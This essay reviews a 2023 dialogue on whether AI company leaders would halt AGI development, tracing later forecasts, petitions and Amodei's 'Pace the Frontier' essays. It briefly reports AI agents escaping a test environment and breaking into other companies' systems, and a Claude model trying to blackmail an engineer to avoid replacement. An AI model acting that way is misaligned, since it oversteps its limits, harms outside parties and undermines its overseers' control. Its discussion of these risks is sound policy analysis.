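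Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. They were right to change their minds, but since one report moved their forecast this far, another could move it back.

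Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

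Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a middle estimate of 2040 for full automation, seven years later than the middle estimate Habryka gave for AGI in 2023. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off an explosion in its own abilities over the next three years. That would require AI researchers to keep finding enormous improvements with a fixed supply of computing and data, and Erdil does not think the evidence for this is strong. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

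Shorter AGI forecasts make an extra decade more or less valuable, depending on how long alignment takes. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, ten more years would delay it until 2038, which falls even further short of the three to five decades that Soares wanted. But someone who thinks alignment needs about eight years of work should value the decade much more than in 2023. That person could expect the work to finish in time without a delay if AGI were ten years away, but would need the extra time if AGI were two years away.

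### How many years would be enough

The AI Futures Project has a more definite plan for a decade than Habryka had. In *AI 2040* the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers spend much of that time working with AI of roughly human ability. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The plan is close to the situation Habryka wanted to explore, in which people have strong AI for a long time before they have the kind that could kill them. At least one person from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization through which Habryka runs LessWrong, worked on *AI 2040* but prefers plans for a longer delay, such as heavy limits on the supply of computing, which in many cases might gain 15 to 30 years.

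In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (1 December 2026), Eli Lifland restated the group's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international deal. Lifland doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research.

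Lifland was answering an essay that Amodei had published the day before. In it, Amodei (2026) says the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and the right choices can make the risk "very small". Amodei wants to slow down but not stop, and does not say how many years alignment will take. Under one proposed measure, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, this would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months.

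Someone can share much of Amodei's confidence in AI-assisted research and still want more time than that. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic expects AI to help a great deal with alignment, and points out that the amount of time it has to do the work still matters. However, a long slowdown is hard to maintain, because governments can monitor large data centres much more easily than the invention of better algorithms. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given result would fall about 60-million-fold in a decade. A slowdown would reduce that rate, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but limits on chips alone might not sustain the slowdown for ten years.

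Lifland's "many years" and Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely are both judgements rather than calculations. The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments of 2025 fit Lifland's view somewhat better, since neither suggests that high confidence is a year away. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

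## Whether the people building AI would choose to stop

Amodei's promise to stop if safety looked impossible bears on the main disagreement in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* Habryka thought that most people who understood the danger of AGI would want to stop building it, and that competition kept them from stopping. Soares thought that few of the people building AGI had really understood the danger, and that most would keep building it even without competition.

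### Almost there, or nowhere near

Habryka found the race towards AGI weird, because the risks did not seem hard for one person to understand and the benefits of slowing down seemed obvious. He could see how incentives had produced the race, but he knew of no law that would make differently organized civilizations race too. He expected AI to disrupt the world enough to give it a "reroll", as with dice, and he thought the result would probably be saner. Not building AI "isn't that hard", he wrote, and "we are maybe almost there".

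Soares answered that a shock fixes a system only if the system was already nearly right. In 2012 he had noticed a lot of pressure in the American electorate and hoped it would rearrange the parties into two he could tolerate, a neoliberal left and a libertarian right. He was right about the pressure, but the parties did not rearrange as he had hoped.

His main example was COVID. He imagined worlds that responded to the pandemic by building vaccine infrastructure, rehearsing for the next pandemic and wiping out common colds for practice. He argued that those worlds must have had something close to that in place before COVID. In our world, his friends drafted preparedness bills that nobody in the House would sponsor.

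Soares overstated this a little, though he was right about the general direction. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a preparedness office in the White House. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had arrived first against COVID, and the United States has since left the World Health Organization.

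The argument is hard to test, as Soares partly admitted when he called his claim about other worlds "an unobservable fact about the multiverse". Nobody can measure beforehand how close a society is to acting well, and after one fails it is easy to decide that it was never close. It also matters whether a shock is a reroll, which makes the starting point irrelevant, or a perturbation, which moves things only a short way from where they were. COVID killed millions of people but left most institutions roughly unchanged, so it looks much more like a perturbation.

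### What the company leaders would do

To judge how close the world was to stopping, Habryka and Soares discussed people who already knew the arguments. Soares cited Elon Musk as evidence that the arguments are hard to grasp. He said Musk had worried about AI for years and now believed that an AI built to care about truth would be safe, because it would be virtuous or would keep humans around as a source of truths. Habryka doubted that Musk meant it. He was willing to bet that Musk would act on money and status, and would drop the idea within three or four years. Soares agreed that Musk might drop it, but pointed out that his earlier answer had been "an AI in every household", and that replacing one bad answer with another would not show that he had understood the problem.

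Musk was still calling truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety in July 2025, when his company xAI launched Grok 4. Within days, users noticed the model looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contentious questions, which is roughly the conflict Habryka had predicted. The deadline for the forecast that Musk would drop the idea is November 2027.

Habryka said he had no clear example of anyone who understood the basic arguments and opposed stopping. He guessed that even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would press a stop button. Soares asked about several hypothetical cases, and Habryka gave these forecasts about Altman, Amodei and Musk:

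| Habryka's chance | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| 35% | Within two years, all three say that they would like to be shut down together with everyone else. |
| 30% | All three would press a button that stops direct work on AGI and turns the world to cognitive enhancement first. The public would know that they had pressed it, and they would have argued at length beforehand with their employees and people on Twitter. |
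| 30% | One of the three, picked at random and running a nationalized American project, would shut it down, probably for a vague reason such as "this is too dangerous". |
| 20% | The three would close a single world project at once, if they controlled it and had a guarantee that no other project existed or would start. |
| 40% | In the same position, they would eventually see something that frightened them and close the project before it was too late. |

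The 30% button forecast is more optimistic than it looks, because all three had to press. If they decided independently, each would have to be about 67% likely to press.

Soares said he was "a few bits lower" on the button. Each bit halves the odds, so three bits would reduce 30% to about 5%. He was also lower on the last two forecasts. He expected the leaders to say "but china", and thought a leader who gained control of a national or world project would proceed "Carefully", pleased to be the only careful person available. He thought the world was somewhat close to an international speed limit on AI, but that the limit wouldn't provide much time or protection.

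### Two years of "but china"

The outcome forecast at 35% did not happen, as none of the three men had asked for a general shutdown by November 2025. All three had raised the risk of catastrophe before the dialogue. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and Altman and Amodei signed a statement that May which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk later supported a Californian safety bill in 2024, while xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released models would be disastrous.

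In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. Amodei responded that export controls on chips were now "even more existentially important". In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely. Signing would have been an easy way for the three to prove Habryka right, but none of them did.

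### The word "pace"

On 4 June 2026, about seven months after Habryka's deadline, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

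A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

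AI lab employees' published comments vary, and Mowshowitz collected several in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", while another thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Soares went through the petition clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and was glad it existed, but he objected to "pace" as a weasel word and wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better but thought the petition would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". If Mowshowitz is right, many people worried enough to sign a petition would not have asked for even the option to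 stop, which supports Soares's view of how far the field was from stopping.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

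Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This was the closest the three leaders in Habryka's forecast came to making it true, though they asked to go slower rather than to be shut down, and did so ten months late.

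Altman soon wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid. But he did not think OpenAI had to wait for Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that the company now writes a "safety case", an argument that a project is safe enough, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

Other leaders opposed even this much. Huamani (2026) quotes two of them in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for new laws because "the market forces are already there". Habryka's forecasts didn't cover either man, but a voluntary halt would need at least Zuckerberg's agreement.

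A commenter on the dialogue argued in 2023 that company leaders were the wrong people to place hope in, and that the public mood was likelier to change than the leaders' minds. In the commenter's view, very intelligent people can talk themselves into almost anything, and founders think their job is to save the day by building something. Most other people hear that a technology might kill everyone and conclude that nobody should build it. Events do not clearly show which change was likelier, since the leaders moved in the same week that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

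### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, is the best evidence on what a company leader would do with Habryka's button. In it he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Habryka had attributed the race to the difficulty of coordinating, which would explain why Amodei considers a pause infeasible but not why he considers it undesirable.

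Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A button that stopped everyone would remove only the first reason, so he probably would not press it, and Habryka's forecast required all three people to press it. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That also counts against the 20% forecast, at least for Amodei. None of these forecasts, including the one about a nationalized project, can be tested directly, because nobody has such a button or a single project to close.

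Altman's position is similar. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the same day he asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Soares's forecasts did much better, though they were vague enough to be easier to get right. "But china" was in the September essay, where Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes almost the same thing as the fallback if there is no global pause, with the leading companies using up their joint lead on alignment research and releasing superintelligence at the last possible moment. Amodei had softened his position by late November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei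 now argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

In September Amodei discussed an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and compared it with Cold War treaties that capped missiles without abolishing them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. The November essay turns this idea into a proposal for American law, which would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research. Anthropic will start with an experimental 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment.

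These measures gain little time, as Soares expected. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the gain. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead over its rivals but a delay of that length barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

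The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and he wants the driver to stop the car.

So far the perturbation argument has held up well. The Hugging Face incident was a large shock, and it moved the companies towards the arrangement Soares had said they were already near. But the argument gives less reason for pessimism if there are several shocks than if there is only one. Amodei thought slowing down was pointless in 2023 and urgent in 2026, so he will be closer to stopping at the next shock than he was at the last, though the next one may not come in time.

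### Two ignored warnings

Habryka's highest forecast, the 40%, depended on people being afraid of AI. He expected many to find it viscerally scary as it grew more competent, and he thought some of the leaders were already terrified in a useful way.

Soares doubted that fear would last. He thought people get very few chances to notice that something is bad before it becomes commonplace. Their mind raises an alert, they dismiss it, and after the second dismissal the alerts stop. His example was Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and described how working there had gradually weakened her objections to theft and fraud. People who run a large AI project also have reasons to keep dismissing the alerts, since admitting the danger would mean admitting that their past assurances were false and that perhaps they should have lost the internal fights they won. Soares said Musk had certainly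 been afraid, but had turned his fear first into hostility towards Hassabis and then into enthusiasm for openness.

Habryka had been thinking along the same lines and added a second stage. When people finally suffer for ignoring a danger, they may become paranoid and "burn everything with fire". He gave the American red scares as an example. Soares saw something similar in organizations, such as the US airport security agency, that are badly hurt once and then add useless procedures for everything.

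The Hugging Face incident fits neither account neatly. By 2026 AI companies had been reporting alarming behaviour in tests for years and had kept building. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic described a test in which a Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. If two dismissals were enough to make leaders ignore later alerts, they should have dismissed this incident too. Instead Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training. People can evidently take a big enough warning seriously after ignoring smaller ones.

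The effect on OpenAI's plans was brief, however. About six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported as a "generational leap" towards AGI, amid an internal argument about how fast to go. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident crossed that threshold when Nolan reported this in July. Soares would expect this behaviour from a frightened company. It is only weak evidence against the 40% forecast, though, because the forecast assumed that the leaders had no rivals, and Altman had several.

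There has been little sign of the overreaction Habryka described. The closest example is probably Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, which Soares is unlikely to call an overreaction.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Soares could not remember any team that had given up its own project out of fear. He had heard one rumour about people who started making bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, then reconsidered and stopped.

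Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards creating a mirror bacterium and stopped once she understood the danger. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have everything reversed, so it might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe.

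She was not the first. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment that might have carried genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria, after a colleague objected. He later helped organize a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering, which lasted until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Scientists then resumed the work under safety rules.

These cases support Habryka on one important point, because Adamala and Berg stopped in response to an argument, before anyone had been hurt. Habryka had wondered whether people would need to get hurt first. But mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, no company was selling them, and Adamala could move to other research without giving up much. Berg's moratorium ended in something much like proceeding carefully. Company leaders have far more to give up. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks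 after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market.
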